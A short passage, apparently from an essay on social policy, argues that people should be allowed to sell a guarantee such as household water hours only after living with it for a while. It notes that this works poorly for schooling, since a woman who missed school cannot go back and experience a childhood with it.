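It would be safer to let people sell a guarantee only after they have benefited from it for some time. A household could live with 6 hours of water for a year and then decide whether it would prefer lower bills. This works much less well for schooling, because a woman who never went to school cannot go back and experience a childhood with schooling.
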